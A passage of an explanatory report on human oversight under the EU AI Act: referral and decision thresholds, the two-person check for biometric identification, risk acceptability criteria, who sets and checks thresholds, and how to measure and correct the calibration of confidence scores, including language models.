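Alert-triggered intervention is the kind of oversight that needs a referral threshold or some other trigger. Somebody has to decide in advance which cases the system will refer to a person. Low confidence is an obvious trigger, but a missing payslip or an applicant unlike anyone in the training data could also be one. The output must be held until the reviewer has checked it, because if the refusal letter has already gone out, the alert only makes retrospective review faster.

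Continuous monitoring means a person watches the system as it works, like an operator in the control room of a gas network. The operator can become involved without a referral threshold, but will probably need alarm limits to know where to look.

The draft's risk management section has a clause on "reaction timeframe", just after the one on identifying risk scenarios. This suggests that a provider should estimate how long a person has to react in each scenario. Suppose the pressure in a gas pipe becomes dangerous after 90 seconds. The alarm sounds after 25 seconds, and the operator needs 20 seconds to notice it, 45 to understand the cause and 15 to close a valve. The total is 105 seconds, so the oversight fails even though everyone does their job. A more sensitive alarm that sounded after 5 seconds would reduce the total to 85, but it would also cause more false alarms. The right setting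 for an alert therefore depends on time as well as on how often the system is wrong.

Another clause, on "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", shows that the drafters expect some systems to leave people too little time to intervene. What a provider must do in that case is not clear from the heading.

Some headings in the draft standard seem to go further than Article 14. The article requires awareness of automation bias, while the draft also has a clause on testing for it. If that clause turns out to be a requirement, a provider who relies on the standard will need more than a warning in the manual. Another clause, in the part on measures that deployers carry out, covers limits to residual risk and may restrict how much danger a provider can leave for the deployer's staff to catch. Like the transparency draft, this one is unlikely to set a number for a referral threshold,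 since BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* also describes a standard that isn't specific to any sector.

By early December 2026, the standards bodies did not appear to have published a result of the public enquiry on the draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure to speed up AI standards. If the enquiry has a positive outcome, the two European standards bodies skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. If this procedure covers prEN 18229-3, a mistake pointed out in September could still appear in the first edition.

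An international draft on the same subject, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, is slightly further along. Its enquiry ran until 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). The draft is titled as guidance, and following it would not by itself give a provider a presumption of conformity with the Act.

### Two people for remote biometric identification

Paragraph 5 requires at least two competent people to confirm each remote identification separately before the deployer acts on it, so the deployer cannot use a referral threshold to exempt confident matches from human review. The decision threshold still determines how many possible matches the two people have to check.

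The word "separately" does much of the work. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both confirm a false match only 1% of the time. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and always follows it, the figure stays at 10%, and the second reviewer has contributed nothing. In practice the figure will probably lie in between, because both people look at the same two pictures and a close lookalike can fool them both. With an error rate p and a correlation ρ between the reviewers' mistakes, the probability that both are wrong is

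p² + ρp(1 − p)

For p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 5.5%.

A second reviewer also increases the chance of rejecting a correct match. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of correct matches, only 81% pass both checks.

The draft standard has clauses on using technical means to prevent unreviewed identifications and on keeping the reviewers independent. The companion draft on logging, of which iTeh publishes a sample, has a clause on recording who took part in the review. Such records would let an authority find out whether two people checked a match or one person confirmed it twice.

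It is unclear which systems the two-person check covers. AESIA's guide says that the Act means only identification, which searches a comprehensive database, and not recognition, which compares a person with a limited set of people selected beforehand. A police watchlist is such a limited set, but the logging draft gives comparing passing faces with a watchlist as an example of biometric identification. The logging draft is closer to the Act, whose definition refers to a reference database and sets no minimum size, so a provider should not assume that a short watchlist avoids the check.

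Only EU or national law can waive the two-person check for police, migration, border and asylum work, so a police force cannot drop it because it is short of staff. The waiver removes the second reviewer, but the rest of Article 14 still applies. For systems that search recorded material after the event, Article 26 also bars police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

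### A reviewer who never overrides

Suppose a loan officer reviews all 150 flagged applications in the example and approves none of them. The officer had every ability listed in paragraph 4 but never used the power to override. Is the system under human oversight?

The absence of overrides can't mean that the system is very good here, as it could elsewhere, because 80 of the 150 applicants would have repaid. If the officer could recognise even one in 20 of those, and each case were independent, the chance of missing all 80 would be 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. The officer is almost certainly adding nothing. The absence of overrides would be much weaker evidence of this if the system had wrongly flagged only two people, because an officer who recognises half of all wrong flags would miss both a quarter of the time.

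Article 14(1) requires a design that people can oversee effectively, and a review that never changes an outcome does not reduce any risk. This weakens any argument by the provider that it has complied because Article 14(4) only requires it to enable the reviewer. If the officer has no time, no access to the applicant's documents or no real authority, the bank has probably breached Article 26 as well. The European Commission's draft guidelines on classification describe proper human review as meaningful and comprehensive in a passage about one of the exemptions from the high-risk class. That passage does not interpret Article 14, but high-risk systems presumably require at least the same standard of review.

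It is harder to prove that human oversight works than that it exists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers checklists drawn from Article 14, which are simple to use but may not show that oversight reduces risk. Such a checklist could also grow indefinitely, with items for the reviewer's skills, the maximum length of a shift and so on. The alternative is to test oversight empirically.

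AESIA suggests one way to do this, a "forced error mode" in which the system deliberately gives wrong outputs to test whether users trust it too much. A bank could add 20 invented applications with unjustified flags to each month's files and count how many the officers approve despite the flags. Invented applications are preferable to altered real ones because no real applicant loses a loan if an officer wrongly accepts a flag.

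### A score that another organisation follows

Sometimes the reviewer works for a different organisation from the one that produced the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and passes the result to lenders. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it made no such decisions because any harm to the applicant came from the lender's independent choice.

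The Court of Justice disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. In the operative part, reproduced by the law firm Michalsons, the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. It left the referring German court to decide whether a national exception allowed the practice.

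The ruling depended heavily on what lenders did with the score. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the Court as saying that a low score leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court took this from the referring court's description, so the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding. The Court also argued that applicants would otherwise lose protection, including their right to meaningful information about the logic of the decision.

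The judgment concerns data protection law and does not interpret Article 14. Still, it shows how a court may treat a person who reviews a score before it takes effect but hardly ever departs from it. The judgment gives no percentage for "almost all cases". A lender that wants to show its officers really decide would do well to record how often they depart from the score and why. A target for overrides would be a bad idea, because officers could meet it by overruling the system at random.

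Article 22 of the GDPR also affects referral thresholds. Suppose an officer reviews only the 60 flagged applicants whose scores are close to the decision threshold, and the system automatically refuses the other 90. Article 14 may allow this, but the 90 refusals are decisions based solely on automated processing, so the bank needs one of the GDPR's exceptions, such as the applicant's explicit consent. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) explains that human intervention is one of the safeguards when a decision relies on consent or on necessity for a contract. A bank that uses a referral threshold must therefore still have staff who can review the cases it did not refer if an applicant asks.

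The AI Act may have a gap here. An agency that builds a scoring system and runs it to produce scores looks like both its provider and its deployer. Article 26 would then require the agency to assign reviewers, although its staff never see the loan decision. It is unclear whether a lender that only receives the score also "uses" the system and so has to assign competent people of its own.

### High-risk with or without a reviewer

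A high-risk system stays in that class even if it has a careful human reviewer, because, according to the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so oversight can hardly be a reason to classify them as not high-risk.

Under the draft, human involvement counts only as evidence for an exemption under Article 6(3), for instance to show that a task is only preparatory. A tool that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions could be exempt, but one that recommends a decision on a particular claim could not, because the Commission considers a specific recommendation to play a decisive role in the assessment.

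This is stricter than the SCHUFA judgment in one respect, because the Commission examines what the provider intended, whereas the Court examined how lenders behaved. A bank may fall outside the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions if its officers regularly and thoughtfully depart from the credit score, but the scoring system is still high-risk.

### A system too fast for anyone to stop

The EDPS considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. Nobody can intervene in time when an AI system protects an electricity network by disconnecting a faulty line within a fraction of a second.

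Article 14 has no exemption for fast systems, but providers need to build in oversight measures only "when technically feasible", and the reviewer's abilities need only be appropriate and proportionate. A sensible reading is that when people cannot oversee each output, they must oversee the system's operation instead. Engineers could compare every disconnection with the fault records, reconnect a line that the system cut off wrongly, and return the network to conventional protection if errors accumulate. Pressing the stop button without a replacement in place would leave the line unprotected, which is not a safe state.

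Much of the protection has to come from the system's design. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* cites recital 73 of the Act, which says that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints they cannot override. AESIA's rule of thumb is that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more demanding the verification and governance must be.

AESIA gives the example of a smart insulin pump with a faulty sensor. The system proposes the wrong dose, and no doctor checks it before the patient receives the insulin. If a pump adjusts the dose every few minutes, no doctor could approve each change. But the provider could set a maximum dose that the pump cannot exceed, and have the pump alert someone when the sensor readings become implausible.

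A system's speed alone does not make human intervention infeasible. A recruitment system might reject 10,000 applicants in a minute, but the employer can hold the rejection emails until the next day, giving recruiters time to intervene.

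## Which thresholds the Act requires and who sets them

Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems, mention thresholds once, in a sentence about testing. People who discuss compliance use "threshold" to mean at least four different things, and a system can meet one kind of threshold while failing another.

### Four meanings of "threshold"

The risk acceptability criterion is the threshold for whether a system is safe enough to sell. Under Article 9(5), the residual risk from each hazard, and the system's overall residual risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes this judgment, but the Act makes the provider responsible for meeting the requirement, so the provider judges first and an authority can disagree later.

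A probabilistic threshold is a pass mark for a test. The European Commission's official online text of *Article 9* requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. The provider also chooses these, but must do so before the test. The Act doesn't explain "probabilistic". The threshold might just be a limit on an error rate, or it might be a limit that the system meets with a stated statistical confidence.

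Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. Its third paragraph requires the provider to declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

The decision threshold and the referral threshold apply while the system is in use, and the Act mentions neither. The provider usually sets a default for each, which the deployer may be able to change.

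| Threshold | Who sets it | Place of record | Example for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk acceptability criterion, Article 9(5) | Provider | Technical documentation, with the description of the risk management system | At most 20 reliable applicants refused per 1,000 applications |
| Probabilistic threshold, Article 9(8) | Provider, before testing | Test plan and test reports | False positive rate of at most 10%, false negative rate of at most 35% |
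| Declared accuracy, Article 15(3) | Provider | Instructions for use | 89% accuracy, with both error rates |
| Decision or referral threshold, in no article | Provider sets a default, deployer sometimes changes it | No prescribed place | Flag every applicant whose risk of default is above 0.3 |

A provider that sets a referral threshold should include it in the instructions for use, because the threshold is a human oversight measure and Article 13 requires the instructions to describe such measures. A deployer that sets its own threshold can record it in its fundamental rights impact assessment, if it has to carry one out.

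### One system, different results

The credit-scoring system from the earlier example wrongly flags 80 of 900 reliable applicants and misses 30 of 100 defaulters. Suppose the provider has set the limits in the table above. A loan officer reviews every flagged applicant and approves half of the reliable ones. Later the bank raises the decision threshold, and the system flags only 40 people, 30 who would default and 10 who would repay.

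| Measure | Limit or declared level | Provider's setting | Higher decision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | At most 10% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| False negative rate | At most 35% | 30% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 89% declared | 89% | 92% |
| Reliable applicants refused after review, per 1,000 | At most 20 | 40 | 5 |

At the provider's threshold, the system passes its tests and matches its declared accuracy, but it produces twice as many wrong refusals as the provider considers acceptable. At the higher threshold, wrong refusals fall well below that limit and accuracy rises, but the system misses 70% of defaulters and fails the test.

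The example also shows a flaw in the criterion, which counts only wrong refusals. A system that never flagged anyone would satisfy it, so the provider needs another criterion for people who receive loans they can't repay.

Whether the provider's setting passes the test depends on what "probabilistic" means. With 30 misses among 100 defaulters, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%. The measured rate is below the 35% limit, but the test doesn't establish with 95% confidence that the true rate is also below it. To establish that at the same measured rate, the provider would need about 350 defaulters in its test set, or about 3,500 applicants. It should therefore set the sample size in the test plan along with the limit.

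### How low is acceptable?

Article 9(5) requires a provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", even if they already meet the provider's own criterion. The provider must then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, train them. A referral threshold is one of these controls, so it comes after the work on the model.

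Legal scholars disagree about whether cost limits this duty. On a strict reading, a credit-scoring company must make every technically possible improvement, and it would never finish because it could always collect more data. On the other reading, the company may weigh the cost of a measure against the harm it prevents. Article 9(3) partly supports this second reading because it limits the duty to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or information.

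Weighing costs is more workable, but it gives the provider a reason to overestimate the cost of an improvement, because the provider pays for it while the applicants bear the harm. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links the strictness of the controls to the severity of the risk, using biometric identification in public spaces and critical infrastructure as examples. It also concludes that the Act needs further guidance and delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts.

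### The draft risk management standard

*AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (prEN 18228), sets out a procedure for applying Article 9. It requires providers to set objective criteria for when a risk is acceptable, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk management standard for that industry, contains almost the same sentence. The European draft has clauses on a policy for setting the criteria, on updating them and on the overall residual risk, and an annex on objective evidence. A provider who follows it will probably have to explain how it chose a limit of, say, 20 wrong refusals, but the draft gives no figure to compare that limit with.

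iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, which reproduces the draft's definitions, describes acceptable risk as a level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". A credit-scoring company has no obvious way to find out how many wrong refusals society accepts. The draft recommends consultation for this purpose, and its definitions allow organisations such as charities to speak for the people affected.

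In the draft, harm means injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these. A bank's losses on bad loans are therefore not a harm, but a debt that made a borrower ill would be. When a provider compares the two kinds of error, it should count only the consequences for people.

Fundamental rights are difficult to fit into a procedure that comes from product safety. According to the draft, an interference with a right need not cause any detriment. For example, someone who accesses another person's information without consent interferes with their privacy even if nothing else happens. A note in the draft adds that severity need not be expressed as a number.

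The draft also distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which allow interference under certain conditions. Freedom from torture is an absolute right. Suppose a system helps officials assess asylum claims, and its provider accepts that 1% of applicants will wrongly be sent back to a country where they face torture. This criterion is objective and measurable, but it allows something the law never permits. The provider would need a different kind of limit, such as a rule that no negative output can lead to a refusal without a full human assessment.

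An annex to the draft covers how protection varies between rights and how to set acceptability criteria for interferences with them. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance but adds no requirements.

### Late standards and missing guidelines

The draft risk management standard entered its public enquiry on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. In Germany the enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). If the standard is published on the listed date, providers of Annex III systems will have eight months to apply it before their duties begin.

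The date could slip. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the quality management draft received 1,288 comments and failed its vote in January. The standards bodies still published that standard by October, so a failed vote need not mean years of delay.

The accuracy standard seems to be further behind. In February, ETUC reported that the working group had finished its draft on accuracy and robustness and was about to send it to the Commission before a public enquiry. There is no public sign that the enquiry has opened. For now, providers must choose their own metrics for Article 15(3).

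The Commission hasn't filled the gap. As of May, its guidance on compliance was still to come, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), and by early December the Commission did not appear to have published it. Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on what counts as a substantial modification, so it still has to produce both.

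### Who should fix the numbers

The case for EU-wide minimums starts from a conflict of interest, because providers that set their own thresholds can save money by setting looser ones. Suppose one credit-scoring company accepts 20 wrong refusals per 1,000 applications and a competitor accepts 60. Both can document an objective criterion and call their residual risk acceptable, but the second spends less on data and testing. A bank that asks only whether the systems comply can't tell them apart. A common minimum would make the two comparable and give applicants the same basic protection at every bank.

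However, it is hard to find a numerical threshold that means the same thing everywhere. In the earlier example of two lenders using the same system with the same error rates, 53% of flags were wrong at one lender and 71% at the other, where fewer people default. A 60% cap on wrong flags would let only the first lender use the system. Capping the error rates would avoid this problem, but a 9% false positive rate is much more serious if a flag leads to a refusal than if it leads to a careful second look.

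EU legislators have been reluctant to set such numbers. When they banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, they had to decide how good the safeguards of a general image generator must be. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) call for state-of-the-art measures that prevent such output, or "sufficiently reduce in each specific case the likelihood" of it, without giving a figure.

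Providers know which data their model learned from, where it fails, and how much another percentage point of accuracy would cost. They can tighten a criterion as soon as the technology improves, whereas a number in a regulation may stay unchanged for years. A legal minimum can also become a target, so a company that could have reduced wrong refusals to five might stop at 20 because the law allows it.

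Makers of medical devices already set their own criteria under ISO's standard, which suggests that the approach can work. But an independent body checks many of those devices before they go on sale, and most Annex III systems will have no such check. Providers also know only so much about the context, since each bank knows its own applicants better than the provider does.

A third possibility is for each sector to set its own values, drawing on the judgment of people who have assessed similar risks for decades. *Risk acceptance criteria*, from the EU's railway agency (ERA), explains that two EU regulations, from 2013 and 2015, deal with when a rail risk is low enough to need no immediate further reduction. Schnurr's call for separate standards with agreed metrics in each field fits this approach. So does the 2026 amendment, which lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where product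 law already protects people equally well.

Hiring and exam supervision have no comparable tradition. Where a sector does have numerical thresholds, they may not protect the people the AI system affects. Banking rules on credit models largely exist to keep banks solvent, and a bank can stay solvent while refusing 80 reliable applicants in every 1,000.

A more basic objection is that nobody should reduce an interference with rights to a rate. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the main difficulty in regulating AI by risk is that the risks are to fundamental rights and societal values. People disagree about what fairness or dignity requires, so choosing a metric is a moral choice. The researchers question whether the bodies that make such choices under the Act have the democratic legitimacy to do so.

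A rate also doesn't show who is affected by the errors. It is the same whether 80 wrong flags are spread across all applicants or all fall on one ethnic group. The 820 correct decisions about other people also do nothing for someone who loses a home because of a wrong refusal.

There seems to be no accepted method for setting an acceptable residual risk to a fundamental right. When asked for methods on a standards forum, Robles answered that the problem often involves subjective values and social norms, and pointed to an internet draft about AI in network management (*Could you suggest methods to define acceptable residual risks to fundamental rights*).

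The objection is right about what a rate leaves out, and a low error count doesn't by itself justify the errors. But providers still need to count them, because Article 9(8) requires thresholds for testing, and a provider who doesn't count wrong refusals won't know that there are 40 in every 1,000 applications.

The weakest point of the present arrangement is that the same company sets the threshold and judges whether its own system meets it. Minimum thresholds for each sector would help most in hiring, education and credit, where no outside body checks a system before sale. Unfortunately, sector regulators would have the least to build on in hiring and education.

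### When the deployer moves the threshold

If the bank's loan officers can't keep up, the bank might lower the referral threshold so that fewer cases reach them. The legal consequences would depend largely on what the provider planned for.

The bank is using the system as instructed if the new value is within a range the instructions allow. If the value is outside that range, the bank breaches Article 26, which requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. The bank also can no longer rely on the declared error rates, because the provider may never have measured them at that setting.

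The bank has more obligations if the change is a "substantial modification". Article 3(23), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 25, a deployer who makes such a change becomes the provider if the system remains high-risk. The bank would then need a new conformity assessment, technical documentation, instructions for use and a risk acceptability criterion of its own.

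Moving a threshold doesn't obviously change the system. A bank that moves a slider in the provider's settings menu looks like an ordinary user, and one that exports the scores and applies its own cut-off in a spreadsheet hasn't touched the software. But the effect on applicants is the same as if the code had been rewritten, and an authority may well consider that effect.

The clearest cases are changes that undermine a requirement. If the bank sets the referral threshold so low that no case ever reaches an officer, and has no other form of oversight, the system no longer satisfies Article 14. There is then a strong argument that the bank has become a provider. Raising the decision threshold from 0.30 to 0.31 would hardly affect compliance, but raising it until the miss rate goes from 30% to 70% probably would, because the result lies far outside the limits that the provider tested against.

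Intended purpose is a harder test to apply. The Act defines it to include the "specific context and conditions of use" in the provider's documents. Any departure from a threshold that the instructions state as a condition of use arguably alters the intended purpose, but that reading is too broad, because every bank that moved the threshold without permission would become a provider. Article 26, which treats a failure to follow the instructions as a breach by a deployer, would have little point if each breach turned the deployer into a provider.

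Providers also can't use narrow instructions to shift all responsibility onto deployers, because their risk management must cover reasonably foreseeable misuse. It is easy to foresee that a bank with a backlog might lower its referral threshold. A provider can prevent this by locking the setting or limiting its range.

Similarly, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can't exclude high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples and general positioning promote them, as datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

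### Who checks the numbers

For most Annex III systems, nobody outside the company has to check the thresholds before sale. Buscemi and colleagues write that providers show compliance either through internal control, in which they verify their own systems, or through assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities have approved for the task.

Article 43 prescribes internal control for seven of the eight areas in Annex III. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. Otherwise it needs a notified body, so delays in the standards lead to more outside checks for face recognition. AI in products that stay in Section A of Annex I goes through the assessment the relevant product law requires.

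The company that sells a credit-scoring system therefore writes the risk criterion, chooses the pass marks, runs the tests and signs the declaration of conformity. The first outsider to see all the figures may be a market surveillance authority, which supervises products already on the market nationally. For systems that banks use in their financial services, that authority is normally the financial supervisor. Affected people can complain to the authority, as EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes, but a refused applicant has little way of knowing that a threshold caused the refusal.

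The Act sets no maximum error rate, so an authority cannot fine a provider for exceeding one, but it can look for other failings. Article 9(8) requires the provider to set the pass thresholds before testing, so a provider who sets them after seeing the results breaks this rule even if the results are good. A provider who declares a miss rate of 30% when its own tests found 50% has supplied incorrect instructions.

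An authority would find it much harder to challenge a provider who set a lax criterion in advance, documented it well and met it. The authority would have to argue that the residual risk was unacceptable without any standard or guideline that sets an acceptable level.

According to EdLaw, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching most duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information. The cap is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €60,000 for an indefensible threshold, which could be less than the cost of collecting reliable test data on 3,500 applicants.

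## When a confidence score can be trusted

Before setting a referral threshold, a provider has to check whether outputs with higher confidence scores are wrong less often. Referring every output scored below 0.80 to a human reviewer achieves little if outputs scored 0.90 are wrong as often as those scored 0.70.

A confidence score estimates how likely an output is to be correct. In the loan example, a default risk of 0.2 means a confidence of 0.8 that the applicant will repay.

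### Measuring calibration

Formally, scores are calibrated if the share of correct outputs among all those with score c equals c:

P(correct | score = c) = c, for every score c

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that no finite test can check this exactly, because a score can take any value between 0 and 1. Testers instead group outputs with similar scores and compare each group's average score with its share of correct outputs. Suppose a provider tests a system on 1,000 cases with known answers:

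| Score | Outputs | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 465 | 93% | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0.10 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of predictions that are correct against their confidence score. If the system were perfectly calibrated, the points would lie on the diagonal. All three points here lie below it, so the system is overconfident.

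The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each group:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06

This average makes the system look better calibrated than it is in the two groups that a reviewer is most likely to see, where the gap is 0.10. For high-risk applications, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap instead. A provider who puts an ECE in the instructions for use should probably include the whole table.

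The ECE also depends on how testers group the outputs. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) warns that changing the number of groups can change which of two methods looks better. Small groups also make the ECE noisier. For 200 outputs scored 0.60, chance can easily produce a gap of up to about seven percentage points between score and accuracy, compared with two points for 500 outputs scored 0.95.

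The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the score and the result, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. Confident mistakes raise it the most, because a wrong output with a confidence of 0.95 adds 0.90 to the sum, while one with a confidence of 0.60 adds 0.36. The system in the table has a Brier score of 0.151, compared with 0.25 for a system that reported 0.5 for every output.

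### Why calibration is not enough

The system is correct in 775 of the 1,000 cases. If it reported 0.775 for every case, it would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but the scores would not help a reviewer choose which cases to check. With the original, overconfident scores, a reviewer with time for 200 cases can check the 200 scored 0.60 and find 100 errors. Checking 200 cases at random, under the constant score, would find about 45.

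A threshold also needs a score that discriminates, meaning it ranks correct outputs above errors. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen error, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect ranking. The three-group system has an AUROC of 0.76, and the constant score has exactly 0.5.

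The Brier score combines both properties. Lin and colleagues describe a standard way to split it into a penalty for miscalibration, a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones, and a term that depends only on the overall share correct. For the three groups, the Brier score is 0.005 − 0.029 + 0.174 = 0.151, up to rounding. The constant score has no penalty or reward, so its Brier score is 0.174, which is worse than the overconfident system's.

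A score can also rank well and be badly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open mathematical conjectures it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. For the 87 that remained after an audit, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). The AUROC, which measures ranking, was still 0.71. The model settled four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, and five of the other 70. Letting the model choose its own problems probably exaggerated the overconfidence, because problems selected for high estimates will include many whose estimates are too high.

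### What recalibration can and cannot repair

A provider can often correct miscalibration without retraining the model. To do this, the provider needs held-out data, which are cases with known answers that the model was not trained on, to learn how to convert the original scores into better calibrated ones.

Temperature scaling does this with a single number, T. If a system chooses between two answers, each confidence c corresponds to an internal value z = ln(c/(1 − c)), and the new confidence is

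c′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. The best-fitting value for the three groups is about 1.26, which turns 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 into 0.91, 0.75 and 0.58 and reduces the ECE from 0.06 to 0.04. No value of T can turn 0.60 into 0.50, because dividing a positive z by T leaves it positive.

Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any step function that never decreases. Here it would replace the scores with 0.93, 0.70 and 0.50, which would reduce the ECE to zero on the held-out data, though probably not on new cases. The extra flexibility doesn't always help. On one image classifier that Guo and colleagues tested, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression reduced it only to 5.0%.

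Neither method reverses the order of the three groups, so recalibration cannot create discrimination where there was none. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had AI agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model then estimated the probability that each solution worked. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the ECE was 0.42, and a method closely related to temperature scaling cut it to 0.01. But the AUROC was only 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.70), so the scores may have ranked solutions no better than chance. Scores that rank solutions this poorly can be almost perfectly calibrated only if they stay close to the overall success rate of 35%, much like the constant 0.775.

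Recalibration also assumes that future cases will resemble the held-out ones, which is often untrue for particular groups of people or after the data changes.

### Noisy cases and unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a bank averages the default risks estimated by two credit models trained on slightly different data. For one applicant, both models give a risk of 0.5, because half of the many past applicants with similar files defaulted. Another applicant has just arrived from abroad with a file unlike any in the training data, and the models give 0.95 and 0.05, which also average to 0.5.

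Uncertainty that comes from noise in the cases is called aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge is called epistemic. Lin and colleagues set out a formula that separates them:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each model + disagreement between models

The total uncertainty is 1 bit for both applicants, the same as for a coin toss. All of it is noise for the applicant with the common kind of file, while for the newcomer 0.29 bits are noise and 0.71 bits are disagreement.

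A loan officer can ask an applicant who is new to the country for a foreign credit record, but may be no better than the models at guessing which of two applicants with the same ordinary file will default. Human review is therefore likely to achieve more in the newcomer's case, even when the confidence scores are the same.

The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate in practice than in the formula. A fresh payslip might settle the "noisy" case as well, and both *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) criticise the usual view that more data removes only one kind. Two models can also agree on an unfamiliar case and both be wrong, because they learned from much the same data. *Position* (2025) shows that these estimation methods overestimate the noise when a model is biased. A provider with only one model cannot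 measure disagreement between models at all.

For unfamiliar inputs, it is safer for the provider to add a separate check than to rely on confidence alone. The check could, for instance, refer every applicant whose income comes from a country missing from the training data, whatever the confidence score.

### Where a language model's score comes from

Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculate a probability for every possible next token. A provider can calculate a confidence score from these probabilities, instruct the model to state its confidence as a number, or run the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. These methods can give very different scores for the same answer.

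Token probabilities are easiest to use when the answer is a single token, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test. For an open question, the model spreads its probability over different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by sampling 50 answers per question, grouping them by meaning and using the largest group's share as the confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on mathematics and factual questions with Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models.

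Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly. The proposed reason is that miscalibration makes a model worse at predicting text, so training tends to remove it if the fix is easy to learn. Many models with further training to follow instructions were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, because the most common answer was nearly always right but had only a weak plurality. Most high-risk systems will probably use models with this further training, so providers can't assume they are calibrated. Customers of many commercial models can't access token probabilities anyway.

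Any model can be asked to state its confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random and always stating 25%. A low Brier score partly reflects knowing the answers, so these figures don't measure calibration alone.

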